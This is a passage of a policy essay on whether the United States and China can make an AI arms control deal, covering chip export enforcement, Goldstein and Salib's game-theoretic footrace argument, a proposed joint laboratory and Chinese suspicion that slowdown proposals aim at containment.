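The Soviet record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Moscow hid a biological weapons programme, but it quit the test moratorium openly and signed the test ban of 1963. They also say that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI because it is behind, yet in December 2026 its advisers rejected an American slowdown that would have helped it catch up. China may still want rules that it writes itself. If the United States can keep advanced chips from China, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, China would find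 it harder to exploit a pause. They do show that enforcement has gaps. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips.

Goldstein and Salib argue for cooperation between near equals in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −3 and calling it off is worth 0. Racing is then better only if its chance of winning is above 75%.

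They accept that a large lead can favour racing, especially if each further step ahead is worth more than the last. On this view, if the United States paused for six months and its rival gave nothing back, the Americans could find a later deal more attractive, because a three-month lead is much less comfortable than a nine-month one. They would also have less to bargain with.

The main difficulty is that a close race also makes cheating more rewarding, because a small secret effort could put one side ahead. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, better funded than any other, that would give both countries the best AI at the same time. They argue that each side would then need to watch only for rival projects large enough to overtake the laboratory, and that such projects would need conspicuous amounts of computing power. This would make verification easier, but each government would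 have to trust the other with its best researchers and ideas.

China would also have to believe that a deal was not meant to keep it behind. The Townhall columnist reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had slowly built nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib wrote in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. That threat would give China a reason to negotiate, but it would also support the Chinese view that American calls for a slowdown are a form of containment.
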